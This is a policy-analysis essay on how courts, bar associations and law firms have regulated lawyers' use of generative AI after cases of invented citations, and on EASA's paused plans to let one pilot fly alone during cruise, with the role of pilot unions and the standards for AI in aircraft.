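Judges began regulating lawyers' use of AI in 2023, after two lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Days after newspapers reported the case, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked its output. Other judges issued their own *standing orders*, which apply to every case before the judge who issues them.

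An order like Starr's lets lawyers use AI as long as they check the citations, which federal procedure already required, so it isn't a refusal. Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, went further and barred lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI to prepare filings, except for ordinary legal search engines. That is a refusal, but it is hard to enforce because a judge usually can't tell whether a well-checked brief began as a chatbot's draft.

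Higher courts have been less receptive to such rules. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a certification rule in late 2023 and decided against it the following year, after lawyers objected. The Illinois Supreme Court went further and adopted a policy, quoted in Midwest Frontier AI's *GenAI Policies for Law Firms*, that AI use by lawyers, litigants and judges "should not be discouraged" if it meets legal and ethical standards, and that courts should not require disclosure in pleadings. But the federal trial court where Starr sits wrote a disclosure requirement into its local rules. There is no reliable count of how many judges have withdrawn or relaxed their orders, because a judge can drop one by taking it off a web page, and private lists of the orders record additions more reliably than removals.

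A disclosure rule could discourage lawyers from using AI even if it permits them to. The clinicians at Johns Hopkins rated colleagues lower for using AI, and a lawyer under such a rule has to give the judge the same kind of information on the front of a brief. A lawyer who expects a similar reaction can avoid AI or use it without disclosing it. Since courts usually assign cases at random, comparing judges in the same court who do and don't require disclosure could at least show whether the rule leads lawyers to avoid AI. Nobody appears to have done this.

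Some judges see no need for special rules. One judge who responded to Jaitley and colleagues lets anyone use AI as long as the arguments have merit and the cases exist, adding, "I really don't care about the source, I care about the result being correct."

### What the bar requires

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest US lawyers' organisation, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published on 29 July 2024. ABA opinions interpret the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. They don't bind anyone directly, but state disciplinary bodies take them seriously. Opinion 512 applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and doesn't forbid any tool.

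*Competence* requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do, and to check its output as closely as the task requires. A lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing has broken this duty, and usually the duty of candour to the court as well. The ABA also thought it conceivable that some tasks would eventually require AI, in which case a lawyer who refused to use it might break the duty of competence.

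The *confidentiality* requirements are the closest the opinion comes to restricting AI use. Many chatbots can learn from what people type into them, so a client's secret could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting their information into such a tool, and boilerplate in the engagement letter isn't enough. The client has to understand why the lawyer wants to use the tool and what could go wrong. The Illinois ARDC publishes a sample consent form and notes in its guidance that a client can't consent on behalf of other people whose sensitive details are in the file.

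The duty of *supervision* makes a firm's managers responsible for clear policies on AI and for training staff to follow them. A firm can satisfy this duty by banning AI, but only if staff know about the ban.

The consent rule gives clients a veto they might not have thought to ask for, but it probably mainly affects which tools lawyers use. A lawyer who pays for a service that doesn't learn from its inputs has much less to explain than one who uses a free chatbot, so the rule steers lawyers towards the safer product. In the model of the leak rate, this lowers the harm per use without requiring anyone to stop using AI.

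The opinion's guidance on fees may slow adoption more, though nobody intended it to. A lawyer who charges by the hour can bill only for time spent. If a chatbot cuts a ten-hour draft to two hours of prompting and checking, the firm loses eight hours of fees. A firm can avoid this loss by charging a fixed price, and 40% of the in-house lawyers in Everlaw's survey expected more variety in how firms charge. Until pricing changes, some firms have a financial reason to adopt AI slowly even if they trust it.

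State bars have taken the same approach. Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing* reports that Alabama's bar encourages lawyers to use AI but warns them against inflating bills. The New York State Bar Association's 96-page *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has separate guidelines on competence, verification, disclosure and consent, fees, and software that records and summarises conversations. A disciplinary committee could check a lawyer's conduct against many of these guidelines, so they come closer to a safety standard than anything the clients or judges have produced.

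### Firms that said no

In *In re Martin*, a 2025 bankruptcy case in Illinois, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief citing cases that didn't support it or didn't exist. The firm told the court that it strictly prohibited AI for legal research and that the lawyer had broken its research protocol. But it did "not identify how it communicated that restriction", according to a passage quoted by Midwest Frontier AI. The judge fined the lawyer and the firm $5,500.

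If the firm had banned AI, the case is a clear example of unapproved use. But a firm in trouble has good reason to describe a vague dislike of AI as a ban, and survey researchers who asked its managers would have recorded one. The Danish workers who didn't know their employer's policy may have been in a similar position to this lawyer.

Two other cases show why a firm's instructions to its staff matter. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case, the firm had no AI policy when a law clerk's ChatGPT research ended up in a filing, and the court penalised the lawyer responsible. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in Wyoming, the judge fined the lawyers who signed a motion with invented cases and removed the drafter from the case. The judge didn't fine the firm, because it had trained its employees not to use its in-house AI platform in that way. Approving a tool doesn't stop people from misusing it, but the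 Wyoming firm had records of its training to show the court.

In early 2025 Hill Dickinson, an international law firm based in England, closed general access to AI tools and let staff apply for permission to use them. The BBC reported that February that the firm had counted more than 32,000 visits to ChatGPT from its systems in a week, along with about 3,000 to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and nearly 50,000 to Grammarly, a writing assistant. Much of this use broke the firm's policy. The firm soon approved some of the requests for access.

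The visits are a poor measure of how many people were involved, because one person can make dozens in a morning. But they do show how much unapproved use can occur at a firm, even in a profession where confidentiality is a basic duty. A later fall in visits wouldn't have shown that the limits worked, because the firm's count would not have included use on phones. The UK's data protection regulator responded to the news by warning that banning AI could drive staff to use it in secret.

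Debevoise's *One of the Biggest AI Risks Is Not Letting Employees Use AI* (2025) makes a similar argument with evidence from finance. Many financial firms banned business messages on personal phones without offering an approved alternative. Staff kept sending them through WhatsApp and similar apps, and US regulators later imposed more than $3 billion in penalties, largely because the firms couldn't produce the messages. Debevoise expects bans on AI tools that record and summarise meetings to have the same result, leaving transcripts on personal devices that nobody can find when a court asks for them.

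The comparison is persuasive about how people respond to bans on convenient tools. It is less persuasive about the cost, because the penalties came from specific record-keeping rules for financial firms, and Debevoise gives no figures for how common unapproved AI use is. Debevoise advises firms to choose a tool, test it in a monitored pilot and start with meetings that involve no sensitive client information, rather than allow unrestricted use.

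A complete ban is also hard to define. Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy that helps firms write both bans and permissive policies, points out that Google puts AI summaries above its search results. A lawyer could therefore break a strict ban by looking up a court's opening hours.

### Counting invented citations

The most quoted numbers about AI in law come from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, usually fake citations. A version from April 2026 had 1,352 cases. By 10 October the total was about 60% higher, at 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in late October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

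These totals don't measure how far AI has spread through the courts, though people sometimes read them that way. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in filings. A case gets in only if somebody uses AI for a filing, the AI invents something, nobody checks it, the other side or the judge notices, and the judge discusses it in a decision that reaches the database. So a lawyer who uses AI every day and checks every citation will never appear.

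The database can grow at the same rate even as lawyers use AI more. Suppose lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings in a year, one in a hundred contains an invented citation that nobody checked, and half of those lead to a decision that mentions it. The database gains 500 cases. If lawyers use AI for 200,000 filings the next year but halve the share with unchecked invented citations, it gains 500 again. It can also gain more cases while use stays flat, because judges are getting better at spotting fakes. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that the clerks run briefs through AI to check them.

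Many of the people in the database are subject to none of the measures in this section except a judge's order. People representing themselves, who have no firm, client or bar membership, accounted for most of the US cases in an analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025). Pfefferkorn attributes their reliance on free or cheap AI tools to the cost of lawyers. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that both they and the lawyers who were caught were most often using chatbots.

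The rise since April shows that there are still many cases of careless use more than three years after the Avianca case, despite fines, newspaper coverage and a good deal of guidance. It doesn't show that bar guidance and standing orders have failed.

### Whether the rules came first

Nearly all of the rules arrived after lawyers had started using the tools.

| Date | Rule or refusal | What had already happened |
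| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | One firm's preliminary rules for staff; Judge Starr's certification order | ChatGPT had been public for six months, and the Avianca lawyers had filed their invented cases |
| 2023 and 2024 | Client clauses against AI | Lawyers could use public chatbots, but few firms had business versions |
| November 2023 | State Bar of California guidance | Judges were already issuing orders |
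| July 2024 | ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Several state bars had published guidance |
| February 2025 | Hill Dickinson's access limits | Staff had visited ChatGPT 32,000 times in a week |
| October 2026 | New York State Bar Association guidelines | Charlotin's database had passed 2,000 cases |

The firm in the first row is anonymous. In an email to staff, published as American Inns of Court's *Preliminary Guidelines for Generative AI use* (2023), its chief executive promised to evaluate the technology and set conditions for using it. The email went out six months before the California guidance, whose date comes from the consultancy Efros. Some firms therefore acted well before their regulators, and at least one did so without refusing AI.

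The client clauses are the only clear case of a refusal that came before the product it restricts. They were a reasonable response to the tools of 2023, and they probably kept some client documents out of approved AI systems. But if the clauses delayed adoption, clients don't seem to have used the delay to write a better standard. When vendors released business versions and promised not to train on client data, the old wording stayed in force, and companies now have to remove it one contract at a time.

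The bar's standards on AI come more from lawyers using it than from lawyers refusing it. Lawyers learned that chatbots invent cases because other lawyers had filed invented cases, and most of the guidance that followed includes a duty to verify citations. Some of that knowledge came from mistakes that hurt people, including clients whose cases suffered. A committee of the New York City Bar Association now wants a national framework for AI written into the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. States that adopted it could discipline lawyers under an explicit AI rule instead of stretching older duties to cover AI.

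## Aviation: the campaign to keep two pilots in the cockpit

Airlines can't fly passengers with one pilot at the controls until regulators change the rules that require two, whereas lawyers could use chatbots before anyone had written rules about them. Pilots' unions are campaigning to keep the two-pilot rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had been preparing to relax them, but in June 2025 it paused that work and published a study that gave little support for the change. The unions welcomed the pause, but that doesn't show that they caused it.

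### What reduced-crew operations would involve

Under extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would be at the controls for take-off and landing, but one would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. Under single-pilot operations (SiPO), one pilot would fly the whole way. Manufacturers have asked for eMCO first.

The savings would come on long-haul routes. Because of working-time rules, airlines carry three or four pilots on the longest flights so that they can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone while the other rested, two pilots might be enough.

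Airbus and Dassault, a French maker of business jets, applied to EASA for approval between 2019 and 2022, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus said crews could "better organise their presence in the cockpit" during cruise. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* lists a pilot shortage among the manufacturers' reasons, and names the Airbus A350 and Boeing's 787 and 777X as the likely first aircraft. Travel Tomorrow also reported that EASA named lower operating costs as a driving factor in a working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency.

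The aircraft would need much new automation. EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, the terms of reference for the rule change, calls for aircraft that simplify the pilot's work, reduce the risk of errors, manage failures and detect when a pilot is incapacitated. The airline would need a stronger ground operations centre, and its solo pilots would need extra qualifications and mental-health screening.

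Much of this is conventional automation. AI would matter most for monitoring the pilot, such as judging drowsiness from a camera image, and for checking decisions that a second pilot now checks.

### From a 2027 target to an open-ended pause

EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2024) scheduled a public consultation on eMCO for 2025, a formal opinion for 2026 and new rules for 2027. On 21 January 2025, EASA moved the target to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*).

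The study followed in June, and EASA announced that researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that eMCO was as safe as flying with two pilots in today's cockpits. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described this as "not unexpected", because EASA had already made clear in its January plan that cockpits would have to change first. EASA said it would concentrate on new cockpit technology for ordinary two-pilot flights, and would consider smaller crews only if that technology was shown to make those flights safer.

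By the end of October 2025 that work had stopped too. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) gives the eMCO task a new title about "smart cockpits" and lists it as on hold, without giving a reason. According to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, EASA had also said it had no timeline for changing the rules and that single-pilot flying was "not foreseeable in the next decade". The 2030 target is therefore probably out of date.

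As of late 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't seem to have announced any plan like EASA's to relax its two-pilot rule, and its recent decisions on single-pilot flying concern small jets. In September it withdrew a single-pilot authorisation for some Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, said extra training and aircraft modifications could justify considering a new route to approval (Ryan, 2026, *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path*).

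ICAO's standards largely leave crew size to the aircraft's flight manual and the airline's operations manual, which national regulators oversee. EASA promised in its terms of reference to follow "any future ICAO work" on eMCO, but ICAO appears to have published no standard on it since. Long-haul flights cross many borders, so European approval alone would be of limited use to an airline flying to New York.

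### What the study found

EASA commissioned the study from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, which worked with the German centre DLR and others. EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework* gives the budget as €930,000. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments for their *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They assessed whether one pilot could manage about 25 situations, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, as safely as two.

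The hardest problem was pilot incapacity. In an older simulation, pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. A second pilot can ask questions and notice sweating, odd inputs or a change of skin colour. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacity. Software that looks for illogical inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods.

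Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, as some airlines already have them do when a pilot naps. But if the pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, nobody would notice for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague in the cockpit takes. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Fatigue made the problem worse. In an Airbus A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots flying alone also reported boredom throughout. Under the concept tested, the solo pilot has to stay strapped in for a shift of two and a half hours, but healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet breaks.

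Earlier research suggests that *sleep inertia*, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The solo pilot can't safely hand over to someone that groggy, but may need help at once. Most of the pilots in the experiment on equipment failures found it hard to wait out a fixed recovery period, and several called it unrealistic in a real emergency, particularly when the person waking up was the captain. Loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask in that time.

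Nobody checks the solo pilot's decisions either. In the experiment on equipment failures, run in an Airbus A350 simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose an unsuitable diversion airport. The pilots discovered the mistake only after the second pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. This is a single case, and crews of two also make mistakes, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking in general.

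Other results were more favourable. Pilots flying alone in normal cruise rated their workload as comfortable or lower. Crews handled a simulated engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot's rest had just been cut short, although that pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Few crews took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The study found that nobody could yet show eMCO to be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit, partly because manufacturers hadn't provided details of the systems they planned to use. Rutten and colleagues say repeatedly that they could not estimate how well those systems would support the crew. The study did not show that eMCO is dangerous. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so eMCO would prolong an existing risk and add new ones.

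Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) made a separate preliminary assessment of full single-pilot flying in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

### Whether the unions caused the pause

Three organisations lead the campaign: ALPA in North America, the European Cockpit Association (ECA), and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). Some coverage links them to the pause. Airport Technology's *EASA Suspends Single Pilot Operations*, for example, mentions union opposition alongside the study's findings.

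| Date | Unions and their allies | EASA and its researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | | Study contract begins |
| Early 2023 | ALPA, ECA and IFALPA form a joint campaign | |
| June 2023 | ECA and IFALPA attend the study's first workshop | |
| December 2023 | ALPA criticises the European plans in its own magazine | EASA opens the eMCO rulemaking task |
| May 2024 | | Researchers offer to publish answers to growing criticism |
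| October 2024 | Transport unions resolve to oppose reduced crews | |
| 9 January 2025 | ECA and IFALPA attend the third workshop | Researchers present their experimental results |
| 21 January 2025 | | EASA moves its target from 2027 to 2030 |
| June 2025 | Unions welcome the study | EASA publishes it |
| October 2025 | | Rulemaking task is on hold |

The campaign began before the timetable changed, so the unions could have caused the change. But the experiments were also producing results during those months. The researchers presented the results to the consultation group 12 days before EASA announced the 2030 target, and EASA could have known about them earlier because it had commissioned the work.

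Part of the delay was probably routine. Under the 2024 plan, the study's final report was due in the third quarter of that year, and it arrived about nine months late. Other projects in the same chapter of EASA's plan also slipped between the 2024 and 2026 editions. Rules for flights at very high altitude moved back by a year, from 2027 to 2028, and so did several parts of the rules on AI. Neither project faced a campaign like the pilots'. It isn't rare for a task to be on hold either, as the 2026 edition had eight rulemaking tasks on hold and 69 active. Ordinary delay might therefore explain about one of the three years between 2027 and 2030, but not all three.

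The clearest evidence of outside pressure is in the project's own *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (NLR and Deep Blue, 2025), which describes the topic as "very sensitive" and records growing attention from professional associations and unions. The project dropped its plans for a LinkedIn account, EASA kept it out of public conferences, and the final event became a restricted meeting of 28 people, short of the target of at least 50. The criticism probably changed how the project communicated, but nothing in the report suggests that it changed the findings.

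Pilots' views influenced the technical analysis in one place. Rutten and colleagues ruled out some of the more direct ways to monitor a pilot, including heart and brain measurements, because they thought pilots would not accept invasive equipment. The pilots in the simulators also rated their own fatigue, and many may have disliked the idea of flying alone, as most pilots in the survey by Kranich and colleagues did.

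But manufacturers could also influence the study, since Dassault took part in all three workshops, Embraer in two and Airbus in the last. If Airbus had a monitoring system that could match a human colleague, showing it to the researchers would have been the obvious way to win the argument, though the company may have had commercial reasons to keep its designs private. Either way, the unions did not cause the gap in the evidence.

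The financial case for eMCO was also weaker than it first looked. Assuming that limits on working hours would stay the same, Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit, only costs for new systems, procedures and training. Airlines could save on pilots only if regulators also let a crew of two work longer. This gave EASA less reason to hurry, regardless of the unions' campaign.

Unions have won without a study like this. In 2018, ALPA used a poll to fight a plan to fund research on single-pilot cargo aircraft, and Congress left the plan out of the law it passed that year. In Europe, though, the evidence suggests that safety concerns did more than union pressure to cause the delay. EASA's terms of reference required eMCO to be at least as safe as flying with two pilots, and no available equipment could do everything the second pilot does. Based on the study's evidence, EASA would probably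 have missed its 2027 target even without a campaign. The unions may have made it easier for EASA to choose a long delay over a short one, but nobody outside the agency can say how much easier.

In *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, Dubois calls the report a "change of heart" at EASA. Internal records from 2024, which people in the EU can request under its access rules, could show what caused the change. The records would support the unions' critics if they showed that officials put off the decision before seeing the experimental results, or cited union opposition as a reason. Union pressure would also look more important if a regulator facing weak pilots' unions approved eMCO on the same evidence while EASA did not.

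The best test of the unions' influence may come later, because EASA could accept a smaller crew once new systems are proven, while the unions' objection is unconditional. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. One of its directors said that AI and automation "must support a two-pilot crew, not replace them". If the systems are proven and EASA still doesn't allow smaller crews, union opposition will be the more likely reason.

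The unions don't regard the pause as permanent. In a statement reposted in Grams luftfartsblogg's *Kommersiell flyging med store fly og og kun èn flyger ligger på* (2025), IFALPA said the study is "not a final verdict". Airbus said it saw a future with "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", a phrase that doesn't specify how many pilots there would be.

### The dispute over the third crew member

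Pilots had waged a similar campaign to keep a third person in the cockpit. Boeing designed the 737 for a crew of two, and the FAA certified it for two before it entered service in 1968. ALPA's policy called for three, and United Airlines flew its 737s with a third pilot. Other airlines, such as Southwest, flew the same aircraft with two.

The dispute peaked in early 1981, when ALPA threatened a national stoppage over a new generation of airliners designed for two pilots. President Reagan appointed a task force on crew size, and ALPA agreed to accept its verdict. That July the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third. United's pilots gave up the third seat on the 737 in a new contract the same year.

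The third pilot lasted about 13 years at United. This is a much better measure of delay than anything available for eMCO, because other airlines, such as Southwest, flew the same aircraft over the same period with two pilots. Keeping the third pilot was also a true refusal, since the law already allowed a crew of two. The campaign against eMCO defends an existing rule, so there is no such airline to compare with.

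The delay protected pilots' jobs and, for a while, gave United's passengers a third crew member keeping watch in the cockpit. It added less to what was known about two-pilot crews. The task force could judge them partly because airlines that had not refused them had built up years of experience, much as the evidence on Epic's sepsis tool came from its users. The task force also recommended how the FAA should assess a crew's workload, but the agency did not publish detailed guidance on minimum crews until 1993.

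Independent reviewers went against the pilots in 1981 and largely supported them in 2025, which suggests that such reviews don't simply follow union pressure. But the jobs in question differed. A flight engineer's tasks, such as managing fuel and electrical systems, were fairly easy to automate, whereas nobody has yet automated the second pilot's most valuable task, noticing when the first pilot is ill or wrong, well enough.

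The earlier dispute also had an agreed way to end, because ALPA promised in advance to accept the task force's findings. Neither side has made such a promise about eMCO.

### What airlines can't hide, and what staff can

The manufacturer designs any change to cockpit equipment, the regulator approves it, and licensed engineers install it and sign the aircraft's records. Inspectors would probably find an unapproved system. An airline couldn't secretly fly with one pilot either, because the rosters and the cockpit voice recorder would show it and the cabin crew would notice. The leak rate for this technology should therefore be close to zero.

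Crew rules are sometimes broken where fewer people are watching. According to Godlewski, the FAA gave "widespread noncompliance" with the rules attached to the Citation authorisation as one reason for withdrawing it. Citations are business jets, and many fly without an airline's rosters or cabin crew. Some airliners also have only one alert pilot for a time, though nobody planned it. In the survey for the EASA study, many pilots described falling asleep on duty or seeing a colleague do so.

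Chatbots on phones don't need certification, so a pilot at a hotel can ask one about a procedure, and a maintenance planner or flight dispatcher can use one all day. The rules for this work resemble those for lawyers. A technician must follow the manufacturer's current manual regardless of how they found the page, but no rule requires proof that a chatbot can find the right one. A chatbot that invents court cases could also invent a torque setting, and the maintenance record would show the technician's signature but not the chatbot's use.

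Nobody seems to have published a survey of unapproved chatbot use among pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance staff or airline planners. The nearest evidence is the Australian study of energy, water and communications companies. Like those companies, airline engineering offices draft documents and look up regulations under strict record-keeping rules, so they probably have some unapproved use too.

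Aviation has a good way to find out about mistakes. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report errors and receive some protection from penalties. Hospitals and law firms have nothing quite like it on a national scale for AI. Searching the NASA reports for mentions of chatbots could show what goes wrong, but not how often people use them, because reporting is voluntary. A list experiment among maintenance staff would better estimate the share who use chatbots.

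### Standards for AI in aircraft

EASA is writing general requirements for AI separately from its work on crews. Its *Terms of Reference*, published in September 2024, set out a rulemaking task on "AI trustworthiness" that starts from existing guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA plans to turn that guidance into specifications that a product can be checked against, then adapt the rules for each part of aviation. By September 2026 it had published its first proposals and was working on how to apply them to individual fields, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

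In the 2026 plan, EASA expects to settle the general specifications in 2027, about a year later than it planned in 2024. Rules for some of the remaining fields should follow in 2028.

Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are working together on a more technical document about how a company should develop a machine-learning system for aircraft or air traffic control, including how it should choose training data and check the result. The first version concentrates on systems that finish learning before they go into service. The groups began in 2019, before EASA opened its eMCO task or the unions formed their joint campaign, and the work has taken longer than they first planned.

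The pause does not appear to have sped up either project. EASA describes its AI task as a response to the EU's AI Act, which would have required it whatever happened to eMCO. The 2024 plan listed the crew study as a dependency of the AI task, but the 2026 plan does not. EASA doesn't explain the change, and the original entry may have been a mistake, since the neighbouring eMCO task has the same one. If the AI task did depend on the study, finishing the study may have helped it proceed, but pausing the crew rules did not.

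The smart-cockpit standard was the most likely to benefit. EASA intended to try new monitoring and warning systems while two pilots were still on board, which is close to the small, reversible steps that Collingridge recommended. If a system missed a sleeping pilot, the other pilot could notice. But EASA has put this task on hold, so for now nobody at the agency is due to write those rules.

The study itself therefore contains the nearest thing to a safety standard for replacing the second pilot. Rutten and colleagues propose that a system for detecting incapacity should perform about as well as a human colleague, who needs 90 seconds on average, according to a simulation published in 1971.
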